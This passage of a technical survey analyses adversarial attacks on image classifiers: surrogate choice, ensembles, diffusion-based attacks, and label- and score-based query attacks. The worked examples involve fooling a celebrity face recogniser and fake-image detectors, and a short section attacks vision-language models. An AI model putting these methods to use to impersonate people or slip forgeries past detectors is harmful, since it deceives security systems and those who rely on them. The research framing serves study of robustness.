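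Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that surrogates lose similarity to the target because altered images don't look like samples from the original data, so a network trained on many of them learns a somewhat different task. Ordinary data augmentation, such as mixing two pictures, also shifts the training data, and they found that it consistently made attacks transfer less well. The augmentations that produced the most accurate surrogates on ordinary images gave the worst transfer, so an attacker can't pick a surrogate by its accuracy.

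One recommendation is to make the surrogate smoother without changing its training data, either by penalising the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image or by using sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours parameters whose neighbours also give a low loss. The penalty improves smoothness more, while sharpness-aware minimisation improves similarity more. Attacks transferred better from surrogates trained with both than from surrogates trained with existing methods.

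A larger comparison, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used four small surrogates and eight larger target architectures. Each came in a standard version and an adversarially trained one. The attack, MIG, averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph and adds momentum. With a limit of 16 brightness levels on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, it left the targets with these average accuracies:

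| Images tested | Standard targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Made on standard surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Made on robust surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Using a robust surrogate has a very large effect when the target is also robust, but it lowers the accuracy of standard targets by only another six points. The surrogate's architecture mattered about as much, since a standard EfficientNet-B0 left the standard targets with 22.8% accuracy, slightly lower than the 23.6% with a robust DenseNet121.

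Robust training made surrogates less effective against standard targets from the same model family. Attacks guided by the standard DenseNet121 reduced the larger DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while attacks guided by the robust DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. The same happened within the EfficientNet and ViT families. Models in the same family probably share many fragile features, and robust training removes some of those from the surrogate.

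Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on features that other networks share. Their attribution maps for a picture of an ostrich highlight the head, body and legs in the robust DenseNet121, and feather texture and background in the standard one. This single example illustrates the idea but hardly tests it. They trained every robust network with a budget of only 2 brightness levels, so their results agree with the first half of Zhang and colleagues' curve but don't test the decline that follows.

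Whether a robust surrogate helps also depends on the attack method. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average success from 12% to 53% with I-FGSM and a limit of 8, but lowered it from 64% to 57% with the stronger combination. The combination's random transformations may already smooth the gradient, so that adversarial training mainly reduces similarity. When the limit rose to 16, the robust surrogate did better again, with 90% success against 85%. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that smoothness matters more for larger changes.

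Success rates against robust targets may overstate an attack's strength. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM has a success rate of 39.7% against an adversarially trained target, but only 17.7% against the undefended InceptionV3. Other weak attacks also score about 40% against the adversarially trained target. That target probably misclassifies many photographs before any attack, and the benchmark's formula counts these errors as successes.

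### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate resembles the target can use several. The simplest method is to average their predicted probabilities, logits or losses and follow the gradient of the result. This favors changes that raise the loss on every surrogate over changes that raise it on only one.

Suppose each of $K$ surrogates has a gradient whose cosine with a shared direction is $c$, and the remaining parts of these gradients are perpendicular to one another. If all the gradients are equally long, their average has a cosine with the shared direction of

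$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + (1-c^2)/K}}$$

If each surrogate's gradient has a cosine of $c = 0.2$ with the target's, averaging the gradients of four surrogates raises the cosine to 0.38, and averaging sixteen raises it to 0.63. Averaging helps less with real networks when their gradients share components that the target's gradient lacks.

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested a surrogate ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and InceptionV3, using I-FGSM with momentum. The attack fooled ViT on 32.2% of images and Swin on 65.3%, compared with 14.5% and 28.1% for the same method on ResNet-50 alone. With only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GRA fooled both targets more often than the ensemble did. Adding surrogates and improving the method are therefore partly interchangeable, and an attacker can do both.

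An ensemble can be built from variants of a single surrogate. The Bayesian method MBA fine-tunes one surrogate and samples many plausible versions of its parameters. In the 2026 benchmark it reached 53.7% on ViT, the best result of any ensemble method. Ghost Networks, which makes variants of a surrogate by randomly disabling parts of it and disturbing its skip connections, reached only 18.2%. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute the weak results of such ensembles to a lack of diversity among their members.

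Averaging surrogates can't remove a bias they all share. If four ImageNet classifiers all respond to collars and hats in a portrait, their average will too. Adding ResNet-50 and VGG-16 to InceptionV3 might make the attack on the celebrity classifier less erratic, but none of the three has learned to tell faces apart.

### Choosing the wrong answer

Every rate so far counts any wrong label as a success. Wang, Ge and colleagues also ran several of the same methods as targeted attacks, with 300 steps instead of 10. The surrogate is ResNet-50 in every row.

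| Method | InceptionV3, any wrong label | InceptionV3, chosen label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T (learns which transformations to apply) | 90.7% | 79.4% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| STM (mixes in other visual styles) | 88.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% | 3.4% |
| DeCoWA (warps the image) | 94.2% | 15.3% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 90.8% | 15.1% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
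| BFA (disrupts internal features) | 84.8% | 3.5% | 52.7% | 1.0% |

L2T, STM, DeCoWA and BSR reached the chosen label at least 99.9% of the time on the surrogate, ResNet-50, so their low targeted success rates on other models are failures of transfer. BFA reached it only 24.8% of the time on ResNet-50, so much of its failure already occurs on the surrogate.

A targeted attack must remove the evidence for the right class and add evidence for one particular class in a form that the target model recognizes. Using an ensemble doesn't guarantee this. The targeted version of plain averaging reached the chosen label on 98.9% of images against InceptionV3, but on less than 1% against each of the four transformers.

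L2T, a general-purpose method, beats Everywhere, which was designed for targeted attacks, on all eight undefended networks tested by Wang, Ge and colleagues. This contradicts their claim that methods designed for targeted attacks, Everywhere in particular, generally do better. L2T's results also show that the gap between targeted and untargeted transfer need not be large, at least when both networks use the same 1,000 classes.

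A targeted attack on the celebrity classifier would make it label Anna's photograph as Beth. InceptionV3 can't guide generation towards that label, because it has no output for Beth and the divergence only rewards moving away from the original outputs.

### When the data and labels differ

Suya and colleagues found that most published transfer attacks use a surrogate trained on the same data as the target, so there is much less evidence about mismatched training data than about architecture.

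In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) varied part of the data when attacking detectors that label pictures as real or generated by a diffusion model. These detectors rebuild a picture and measure the error, which tends to be smaller for generated pictures. DIRE uses DDIM inversion and compares pixels. LaRE² measures how well a diffusion model predicts noise added to a compressed version of the picture. AEROBLADE compresses and decompresses the picture and measures the difference with LPIPS.

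Each detector had a separate version for each of four image generators. The attack could change colour values by up to 8 brightness levels, and it reduced accuracy almost to zero when it used the target's own gradient. Perturbations made on a detector for one generator usually also fooled the same type of detector for another generator. When the type of detector differed as well, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%, though these averages include some pairs with the same generator.

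Jiang and colleagues found that the targets gave nearly every picture the same label, which yields an accuracy of about 50% on a test set that is half real and half generated. The same accuracy could come from mislabeling half of each group. A forger would succeed completely if the targets' one label were "real" and fail completely if it were "generated".

Jiang and colleagues tested each detector on pictures of pure noise to find its default label. AEROBLADE labeled all of them real, while DIRE trained on one of the generators labeled all of them generated. If attacked pictures trigger the same defaults, a forger would always get past AEROBLADE and never past that version of DIRE, although both would score 50%.

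The perturbations did more damage than random noise of the same maximum size, which left DIRE with about 85% accuracy and LaRE² with about 75% on pictures from the generator FLUX. But the surrogate and target were more alike than the term "fully black-box" suggests, because the real pictures always came from ImageNet and every detector chose between the same two labels. The experiment shows that attacks can still work when the generator and detection method change, but it provides little evidence about surrogates whose labels differ from the target's.

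### CLIP and other surrogates without fixed labels

CLIP, the image-and-caption network mentioned earlier, can get around missing labels. It is trained to turn a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions when the picture and text match. An attacker can write a caption for each of the target's classes, such as "a photo of Anna", and use the cosine between the picture's vector and each caption's vector, multiplied by a constant, as that class's logit.

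Suppose the cosines for Anna, Beth and Carol are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25. Multiplying them by a constant of 100 gives logits of 28, 26 and 25, which softmax converts to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The attacker then has a surrogate with the target's label space and can compute a gradient that lowers Anna's probability or raises Beth's.

This only works if CLIP has learned which face belongs to which name. That is plausible for celebrities, whose captioned photographs are common online, but not for the employees in a company's private face-recognition system. For those employees, the attacker could leave out the captions and push the picture's representation away from that of the original, or towards that of a photograph of Beth. CLIP was trained on captions that describe far more than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its representation of a portrait may be more useful than InceptionV3's. Repeating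 the attack on the celebrity classifier with CLIP in place of InceptionV3 would test this.

A surrogate doesn't need class labels. DSVA, one of the attacks in the 2026 benchmark, trains a perturbation generator against DINO, which learned to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches. The generator learns to change the features these networks compute, without a classification loss.

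DSVA's images fooled InceptionV3 89.3% of the time, VGG-16 90.3% and ViT 56.3%. All three rates are higher than GRA's with a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on fully labelled data. DSVA's surrogates, DINO and MAE, were trained without the targets' labels, but their standard versions use ImageNet photographs, so they were probably trained on much the same images as the targets. A face recogniser attacked through InceptionV3 has different labels and different training images from its surrogate.

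## Generation methods designed to depend less on the surrogate

Most methods in the previous section improve transfer by changing how the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient. Several diffusion attacks also change how the image is generated, for example by limiting which parts of the latent can change. All the attacks below are pure transfer attacks, unlike the black-box version of Semantic Transformation.

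### DiffAttack's search for a latent

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from captions. The attack needs a photograph, the name of its class and a surrogate that can output that class. Stable Diffusion compresses the photograph from 150,528 colour values to 3,136 numbers at the size used here. It adds and removes noise in this compressed form, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

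DiffAttack divides denoising into 20 steps but reverses only the last 5 to get the latent. The latent is therefore a partly noisy version of the photograph and still contains its layout. Before the attack, the method slightly adjusts the diffusion model's input so that the unchanged latent closely reproduces the photograph. It then adjusts the latent over 30 rounds, much as the latent-only version of Semantic Transformation does, backpropagating the surrogate's gradient through all 5 steps.

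The attack minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -10\,J + 10{,}000\,V + 100\,D$$

$J$ is the surrogate's classification loss for the true label, $V$ measures how unevenly the diffusion model's attention is spread over the picture, and $D$ measures how much the picture's structure has changed.

$J$ requires a surrogate whose classes include the image's true class, so InceptionV3 can guide the attack on a photograph of a pineapple but not on Anna's portrait. Chen and colleagues suggest using the surrogate's predicted class as the caption if the true class is unknown. For Anna's portrait, InceptionV3 might predict "bow tie", and the attack would then concentrate on her collar.

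### The diffusion model as a second surrogate

To follow a caption, Stable Diffusion calculates how relevant each word is to each location in the picture. This is called cross-attention. In the journal version of the paper, Chen and colleagues give the formula as

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $Q$ has a row of numbers for each location, $K$ has one for each word, and $d$ is the length of a row. Softmax makes each location's values add up to one across the words. With a caption that mentions bananas and a pineapple, the values for "pineapple" are highest where the pineapple is. Chen and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model can recognise objects, although nobody trained it as a classifier.

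DiffAttack averages these values for the class name over the denoising steps, and $V$ is the variance of the averages across the picture. Suppose the picture has only four locations, with averages of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 for "pineapple". Their variance is 0.0675. If an edit changes them to 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the variance falls to 0.0025, and attention to the word is no longer concentrated in a clear region. The term rewards even attention, whether high or low, so a value of 0.9 everywhere would give a variance of zero.

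In the attack by Chen and colleagues, an edit has to disturb both the surrogate's prediction and the diffusion model's link between an object and the word for it. They call this an implicit ensemble. The edit should therefore depend less on the surrogate's quirks. They expect this to work for most kinds of object because Stable Diffusion can generate a wide range of them.

### Preserving the content

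The structure term $D$ uses self-attention, which relates each location in the image to the other locations rather than to words. DiffAttack keeps an unchanged copy of the latent and penalises differences between the copy's self-attention values and those of the altered latent. This discourages changes to shapes and layout but leaves some freedom to alter textures.

The number of reversed steps has a larger effect on picture quality. With InceptionV3 as the surrogate, reversing 10 steps without the other safeguards gave an FID of 97.9, and reversing 5 gave 66.7. Adding the structure term and the better reconstruction lowered the FID to 62.3, compared with 57.8 for the original photographs.

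These safeguards make the attack weaker. In a test with VGG-19 as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the mean accuracy of ten other classifiers to 38.2%. Without the structure controls, mean accuracy fell to 25.5%, but FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2. An attack can therefore look more transferable simply because it allows larger changes.

Chen and colleagues also tried confining the edits to the main object. With InceptionV3 as the surrogate, this improved FID from 62.3 to about 59 but raised the other classifiers' accuracy from 65.4% to between 73% and 77%. They suspect that classifiers also use the background, so leaving it unchanged preserves some of the evidence for the right class.

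### How much the second surrogate helps

Chen and colleagues removed parts of DiffAttack to see what each contributes, again with InceptionV3 as the surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Version | Mean accuracy, ten standard classifiers | Mean accuracy, four adversarially trained classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct changes to the pixels, no diffusion model | 74.5% | 68.0% | 69.2 |
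| DiffAttack without the attention term | 66.5% | 46.9% | 61.6 |
| Full DiffAttack | 65.4% | 47.8% | 62.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from generating the picture with a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues explain that denoising removes fine, noise-like changes, which tend to fit one surrogate, and leaves larger, meaningful ones that other classifiers also respond to. The second surrogate adds very little, at least with InceptionV3. The attention term lowers accuracy by about one point on the standard classifiers and raises it by about one point on the adversarially trained ones.

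An ordinary classifier is a much better second surrogate. When Chen and colleagues kept VGG-19 and replaced the attention term with Swin-B, mean accuracy on the remaining nine classifiers fell from 37.8% to 27.6%. Replacing the term with CLIP barely changed mean accuracy over ten classifiers (37.3% instead of 38.2%). CLIP strengthened the attack on the transformer ViT-B, whose accuracy fell from 52.9% to 46.1%, but weakened it on ResNet-50, whose accuracy rose from 21.1% to 27.2%.

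Two other experiments show that a better fit to the surrogate can reduce transfer. In the first, the attack pushed the picture towards the four most likely wrong classes. InceptionV3's accuracy fell from 13.9% to 5.9%, but the other classifiers' accuracy rose from 65.4% to 69.1%. In the second, the attack changed the numerical form of the caption instead of the latent. It fooled InceptionV3 slightly more often, but the other classifiers' accuracy was 80.1%.

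DiffAttack doesn't make up for a poor surrogate either. It left 65.4% accuracy with InceptionV3 as the surrogate, compared with 22.2% to 46.8% with the eight other surrogates that Chen and colleagues tried. InceptionV3 is also one of three surrogates with which a pixel attack transferred better than DiffAttack. PI-FGSM, which spreads its changes over patches, left 58.4% accuracy with InceptionV3, although its FID was much worse at 92.5.

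Chen and colleagues also tested DiffAttack against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model. After this treatment, InceptionV3's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 27.8% on DiffAttack's images and from 0% to 21.5% on PI-FGSM's. They count DiffAttack's smaller rise as greater robustness, although InceptionV3 was still less accurate on PI-FGSM's images.

DiffAttack is expensive. It took about 30 seconds and 14 gigabytes of memory per picture, while PI-FGSM took 0.6 seconds and 0.4 gigabytes.

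### ACA, APA and NatADiff

ACA also starts from a photograph and uses the surrogate to adjust the photograph's latent. To help the attack transfer, it searches along the manifold of natural images, the small fraction of possible pixel combinations that look like photographs. This should exclude noise that affects only the surrogate. However, the search can end at a natural image that differs from the original. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* shows samples in which ACA added a second aircraft to one picture and redrew the surroundings of a van, a tank and a motorcyclist in others.

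APA also edits a photograph, but it combines the surrogate's gradients from several diffusion steps. A gradient from one step may reflect details of the picture that are specific to that step. Combining several presumably favours changes that stay useful throughout denoising, much as OPS combines gradients from many altered copies of a picture. APA's two variants, APA-SG and APA-GC, kept the layout of the samples but left visible flaws, such as a distorted brick wall and scribble-like marks on a racetrack.

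NatADiff generates a new picture from noise, using a caption that names both the true class and a wrong class chosen beforehand. A surrogate's gradient guides the denoising. NatADiff also uses time-travel sampling, which adds noise back and repeats some of the denoising steps so that the diffusion model can blend the changes into the picture.

NatADiff's double caption could plausibly help its images transfer to other classifiers. If a picture of a mushroom has some features of an umbrella, any classifier that has learned what umbrellas look like may respond to them. But a picture with enough features of both may have no single right label. The same problem arose with Latent Masking, which put Beth's features into Anna's portrait.

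### Five attacks under the same conditions

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* uses these attacks as baselines for a method that queries the target, and compares them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each of eleven standard classifiers, it averages the classifier's accuracy under attacks generated with the other classifiers as surrogates. It also tests four adversarially trained classifiers, each against attacks from nine surrogates.

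| Attack | Mean accuracy, eleven standard classifiers | Mean accuracy, four adversarially trained classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 83.2% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 43.9% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 35.4% | 64.8 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 34.5% | 66.1 |
| APA-SG | 28.0% | 26.0% | 65.2 |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 16.5% | 72.0 |

APA-GC is by far the strongest attack in the table and has the worst FID. But a stronger attack doesn't always have a worse FID, since APA-SG lowers the standard classifiers' accuracy by 11 points more than DiffAttack does at almost the same FID. APA-GC lowers accuracy by another 10 points but raises FID by about 7. FID may not be a fair measure for every attack, though.

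The diffusion attacks compare well with older ones. S²I-FGSM, a pixel attack that varies the image's frequencies, left 41.9% accuracy with an FID of 77.2. NCF, which changes colours, left 58.4% with an FID of 67.6. DiffAttack transfers only slightly better than S²I-FGSM, leaving accuracy 2.5 points lower, but its FID is much lower.

NatADiff's results are unusually consistent across classifiers. Accuracy on its images ranges from 30% to 38% across the eleven standard classifiers, compared with 22% to 39% for APA-SG. This consistency would be expected if NatADiff relies on visible features that every classifier has learned, but it could also arise if the images no longer clearly show the original class. These accuracy figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

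Adversarial training does not reduce the proportion of accuracy lost to APA. On both standard and adversarially trained classifiers, APA-GC reduces accuracy to about 20% of its original level and APA-SG to about 31%. DiffAttack reduces it to 44% on the standard classifiers and 53% on the adversarially trained ones, so the training does help against DiffAttack. As with Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts, resistance to small per-pixel changes may not extend to larger edits. The surrogates differ slightly between the two groups of classifiers, so small differences between the groups' results are unreliable.

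### InSUR: generation from an instruction

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces InSUR, an attack that needs only a written instruction and a surrogate. The instruction might request a realistic image of a boat, specifically a canoe. The attack succeeds if a classifier labels the image as something other than a boat, so mistaking the canoe for another kind of boat doesn't count.

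Like AdvDiff, InSUR adjusts the image during denoising. The surrogate's gradient on an unfinished image may point in a different direction from its gradient on the finished one, so later steps can undo an early change. Before each adjustment, InSUR therefore roughly previews the finished image in up to four large denoising jumps. The surrogate classifies the preview, and InSUR backpropagates the gradient through the jumps to the unfinished image. It then adjusts that image and takes one normal denoising step.

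Early changes are then more likely to persist, and the remaining steps can blend them into the scene. InSUR also generates a second image from the same starting point without the attack and limits how much the two can differ.

Hu and colleagues tested the preview with ViT-B as the surrogate. Across six classifiers, including ViT-B itself, success averaged 43.3% without the preview, 54.7% with one jump and 60.1% with up to four. They report almost 100% success on ViT-B with and without the preview, so average success on the other five must have risen from about 32% to about 52% with up to four jumps.

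InSUR's success rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because they count only cases in which the classifier correctly labels the picture generated without the attack. InSUR also uses broader classes, which make success harder. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its average success was 62.0% with the original ImageNet labels and 47.9% with the broader classes.

The comparison with AdvDiff is also hard to interpret. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the original labels, AdvDiff's average success rate was only 4.9%. That average covers six classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, so AdvDiff can't have fooled ResNet-50 more than about 29% of the time, although it almost always fooled it in Dai and colleagues' own tests. The low average therefore mostly reflects AdvDiff's failure on its own surrogate rather than poor transfer.

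InSUR can also weaken the instruction's influence near the edges of the picture, which gives the attack more freedom to change the background. This raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3% when the limit on changes was tight, but made no difference when the limit was looser. The result is consistent with DiffAttack, which transferred less well when it left the background unchanged.

In a smaller experiment, Hu and colleagues used a CLIP network as the surrogate and attacked models that answer questions about pictures. Each model had to choose between a police car, an ambulance, a taxi and a school bus. The preview raised success from 16% to 35% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 11% to 22% on LLaVA, though the percentages suggest that the experiment used only about 40 pictures. The preview also raised success on the surrogate, from 77.5% to 97.5%, so some of the gain on the question-answering models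 may come from a stronger attack on the surrogate.

### IDATA: deeper edits and broader changes

IDATA, an attack by Pan and colleagues, starts from a photograph and its class name. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. It reverses 20 of 50 diffusion steps, compared with DiffAttack's 5 of 20, so later denoising can reshape the changes more. Its loss combines the surrogate's classification loss with an LPIPS penalty.

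Pan and colleagues restrict their attack to low frequencies, the broad variations in an image, and expect this to help it transfer to other classifiers. A wavelet transform divides the latent into two-by-two blocks of values and separates each block's average from the differences within it. The attack can change only the average, so all four values rise or fall together. They argue that broad variations carry the shapes and meaning that classifiers share, while fine detail is more specific to one surrogate.

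The paper's own experiment doesn't support the claim about transfer. Adding the restriction to the constant-memory version lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, but made the images look more like the originals, improving LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138. DiffAttack's content controls similarly reduce transfer while making the changes less visible.

Pan and colleagues use the same 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers as the comparison above, but report results for each surrogate separately. They also report the share of wrong labels instead of the remaining accuracy, and include photographs that a classifier mislabeled even before the attack. The table shows the average success rate on the ten classifiers other than the surrogate.

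| Surrogate | DiffAttack | ACA | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.9% | 60.5% | 62.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 36.7% | 37.6% |
| Swin-B | 61.2% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B | 53.1% | 55.2% | 56.6% |

For InceptionV3 as the surrogate, Pan and colleagues report higher averages than the table here, such as 43.0% for IDATA, because that part of their table includes InceptionV3's own errors, which are left out here. IDATA's success rate is 25 points higher with ResNet-50 as the surrogate than with InceptionV3, but only 3 points higher than DiffAttack's.

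IDATA's advantage over ACA is mostly in picture quality. Its LPIPS distances stay below 0.14, while ACA's are 0.38 or 0.39. ACA's FID is between 77 and 85 in Pan and colleagues' results but 64.8 in the previous table. Differences in the attack's settings might explain this gap, so ACA's ranking on picture quality is uncertain.

With Mixer-B as the surrogate, IDATA succeeded against the four adversarially trained classifiers on 62.8% of pictures, compared with 61.0% for ACA and 47.5% for DiffAttack. Purification with DiffPure also reduced IDATA's success on Mixer-B the least, by 6.8 points, compared with 13.9 for DiffAttack and 15.8 for ACA.

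Classifying bird species or car models is somewhat closer to face recognition, because the classes look alike. In Pan and colleagues' tests on birds with a SENet154 surrogate, IDATA succeeded on 69.9% of pictures and DiffAttack on 47.5%. Their comparison didn't include NCF, but Chen and colleagues reported 84.5% success for it with the same surrogate and bird dataset. Colour often distinguishes one bird species from another, so some of NCF's edits may have removed the evidence for the correct label.

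## Attacks that query the target

An attacker who relies entirely on transfer finds out whether an image works only after submitting it. Queries let the attacker correct mistakes earlier, and with enough queries the attacker no longer needs a surrogate. The number of queries needed depends heavily on what the target returns.

### LatentHSJA: following the boundary with labels

Wang and colleagues' black-box attack uses the target's labels only to decide when to stop. Labels can also guide a search, but only near a decision boundary, because elsewhere a small edit leaves the label unchanged. LatentHSJA, the attack in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022), therefore starts with an image on the other side of the boundary. To get the celebrity classifier to label Anna as "Beth", it takes a photograph that the classifier already labels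 "Beth" and makes it look more and more like Anna without losing that label.

An encoder network converts both photographs into latents of StyleGAN2, a GAN that here generates a face from 9,216 numbers. The search then follows HopSkipJump, an earlier label-only attack on pixels. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes, HopSkipJump finds the boundary with a binary search, estimates which way it faces, and moves accordingly. The binary search first tests the face halfway between the two latents. If the label is "Beth", a boundary must lie in the half nearer Anna, so the attacker tests the middle of that half next. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance.

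At the boundary, the attacker nudges the latent in $N$ random directions $u_k$ and sets $\phi_k$ to +1 if the label is still "Beth" and −1 if it isn't. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use the same kind of estimate, which in simplified notation is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \phi_k u_k$$

Suppose the latent has only two numbers. The nudges (1, 0.2) and (0.5, −1) keep the label "Beth", while (−0.8, 0.6) and (−1, −0.4) lose it. Reversing the signs of the last two and averaging all four gives (0.83, −0.25), so raising the first number seems the best way to keep the label. The attacker takes a step in the averaged direction, then searches back towards Anna's latent, usually reaching a boundary point closer to it than the last one.

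LatentHSJA therefore succeeds every time by construction, which explains its 100% success on the gender classifier in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The final face's resemblance to the original is a more informative measure. Na and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on the same 307 celebrities and measured the LPIPS distance after various numbers of queries.

| Queries | LatentHSJA | HopSkipJump on pixels |
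|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.119 | 0.287 |
| 5,000 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

LatentHSJA does much better at first because even its early candidates are realistic faces, but it improves little after 5,000 queries. The comparison also favours LatentHSJA because Na and colleagues measured its distance from the face that StyleGAN2 rebuilt from Anna's latent, so the measurement excludes any likeness lost in encoding her photograph.

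Khine and colleagues avoid most of that loss by adding only the difference between two generated images to the original photograph:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

Here $G$ is the decoder, $z_s$ is the photograph's latent and $z$ is the altered latent. If $z = z_s$, the last two terms cancel and the output is exactly the original photograph. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, this method reached an LPIPS of 0.075 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.290 for HopSkipJump on pixels. Khine and colleagues also argue that the method doubles the number of dimensions available to the search, but their theorem proves only that the number at most doubles, not that it increases.

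LatentHSJA also needs a starting image with the desired label. Na and colleagues found that randomly generated faces can supply one. The classifier assigned 242 of its 307 labels at least once among 1,000 faces from a generator trained on CelebA-HQ, and 183 with a generator trained on FFHQ. These faces may resemble the people named by their labels, so finding one is not in itself a successful attack.

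### AdvDiffEdit: accepting or rejecting noise

AdvDiffEdit, which Wang and Cullina present in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026), uses labels without estimating a direction. It adds random noise to a photograph's latent, uses the diffusion model to generate a one-step preview of the clean picture, and queries the target with that preview. If the target still labels the preview correctly, AdvDiffEdit tries another noise sample, up to 50 at each noise level.

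When a sample produces a wrong label, the attack tries small variations of the noise. It keeps a variation only if the preview is still misclassified and is closer to the original photograph. It then denoises the picture fully and queries the target again. If denoising restores the correct label, the attack repeats the procedure on the result with less noise. If no sample produces a wrong label, it adds more noise.

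AdvDiffEdit fooled ResNet-50 on 96.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with about 1,000 queries per image, but it needed fairly large edits. In a separate test without the refinement stage, its success rate was 5.6% when the noise level was capped at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 97.3% when the cap was 0.6. Random sampling evidently has trouble finding the smaller changes that a gradient would reveal.

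The resulting images also transferred to three classifiers that the attack never queried, fooling them 59.5% of the time on average, almost as often as DiffAttack's images made with ResNet-50's gradient (61.7%). HopSkipJump's pixel images fooled them only 7.1% of the time. Wang and Cullina attribute this low rate to high-frequency noise that fits one particular boundary. It may also be low because HopSkipJump is designed to end right beside ResNet-50's boundary, so a classifier whose boundary is slightly further away will still label the image correctly.

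### Estimating a gradient from scores

Scores make small edits informative even when the label stays the same. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* uses them to replace the surrogate's gradient with an estimate of the target's own. Let $S(x) = \ln p(y \mid x)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the target gives to the strongest wrong class $y$. The attacker moves the latent a small distance $\eta$ in each of $q$ random directions and computes

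$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x)}{\eta}\, u_k$$

This is a finite-difference estimate, which measures a slope by comparing the output at two nearby points. Suppose again that the latent has two numbers and the target currently gives "Beth" a probability of 24%. With $\eta = 0.05$, the attacker tries two directions.

| Direction | Probability of "Beth" | Change in its logarithm | Change divided by $\eta$ |
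|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 25.9% | +0.076 | +1.5 |
| (−0.6, 1.2) | 21.3% | −0.119 | −2.4 |

The estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1.5\,(1,\ 0.5) - 2.4\,(-0.6,\ 1.2)\right] \approx (1.5,\ -1.1)$$

The attacker should therefore raise the first number and lower the second.

The real latent has 3,136 numbers, and the attack tries only 30 directions per estimate. For $n$ numbers and $q$ random directions, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{q/(q+n+1)}$, which is 0.10 here. This is below the average of 0.141 that Zhang and colleagues measured between two CIFAR-10 networks. But the estimate's errors are random, so new queries partly cancel them. If the gradient stayed the same, twelve estimates together would reach a cosine of about 0.32. Recomputing a surrogate's gradient at the same image repeats the same errors.

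### The attack during denoising

Like DiffAttack, the method reverses the last 5 of 20 diffusion steps. It then adjusts the latent once before denoising and once after each of the five denoising steps, using up to 120 queries each time, or up to 720 per image. Each adjustment uses only the signs of the estimated gradient and can change a latent value by at most 0.1. The remaining denoising steps then blend the changes into the picture.

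The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and attacked eleven standard classifiers separately. The strongest version without extra guidance, Latent-ZOsignSGD, cut mean accuracy to 12.1% with an FID of 59.6, while the best transfer baseline, APA-GC, cut it to 17.7% with an FID of 72.0. The untouched photographs had an FID of 57.8, so Latent-ZOsignSGD's images lost very little quality by this measure.

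With half as many queries, accuracy was 21.3%, which is worse than APA-GC's result. The comparison also somewhat understates transfer attacks, because APA-GC's figure is an average over all the other classifiers as surrogates, and an attacker who chose a good surrogate would probably do better.

The attack's success also depends on how it uses the scores. A version that changes one latent value at a time left the target with 70.8% accuracy after the same 720 queries. With so few queries, it never changes most of the values, whereas Latent-ZOsignSGD adjusts all of them at once.

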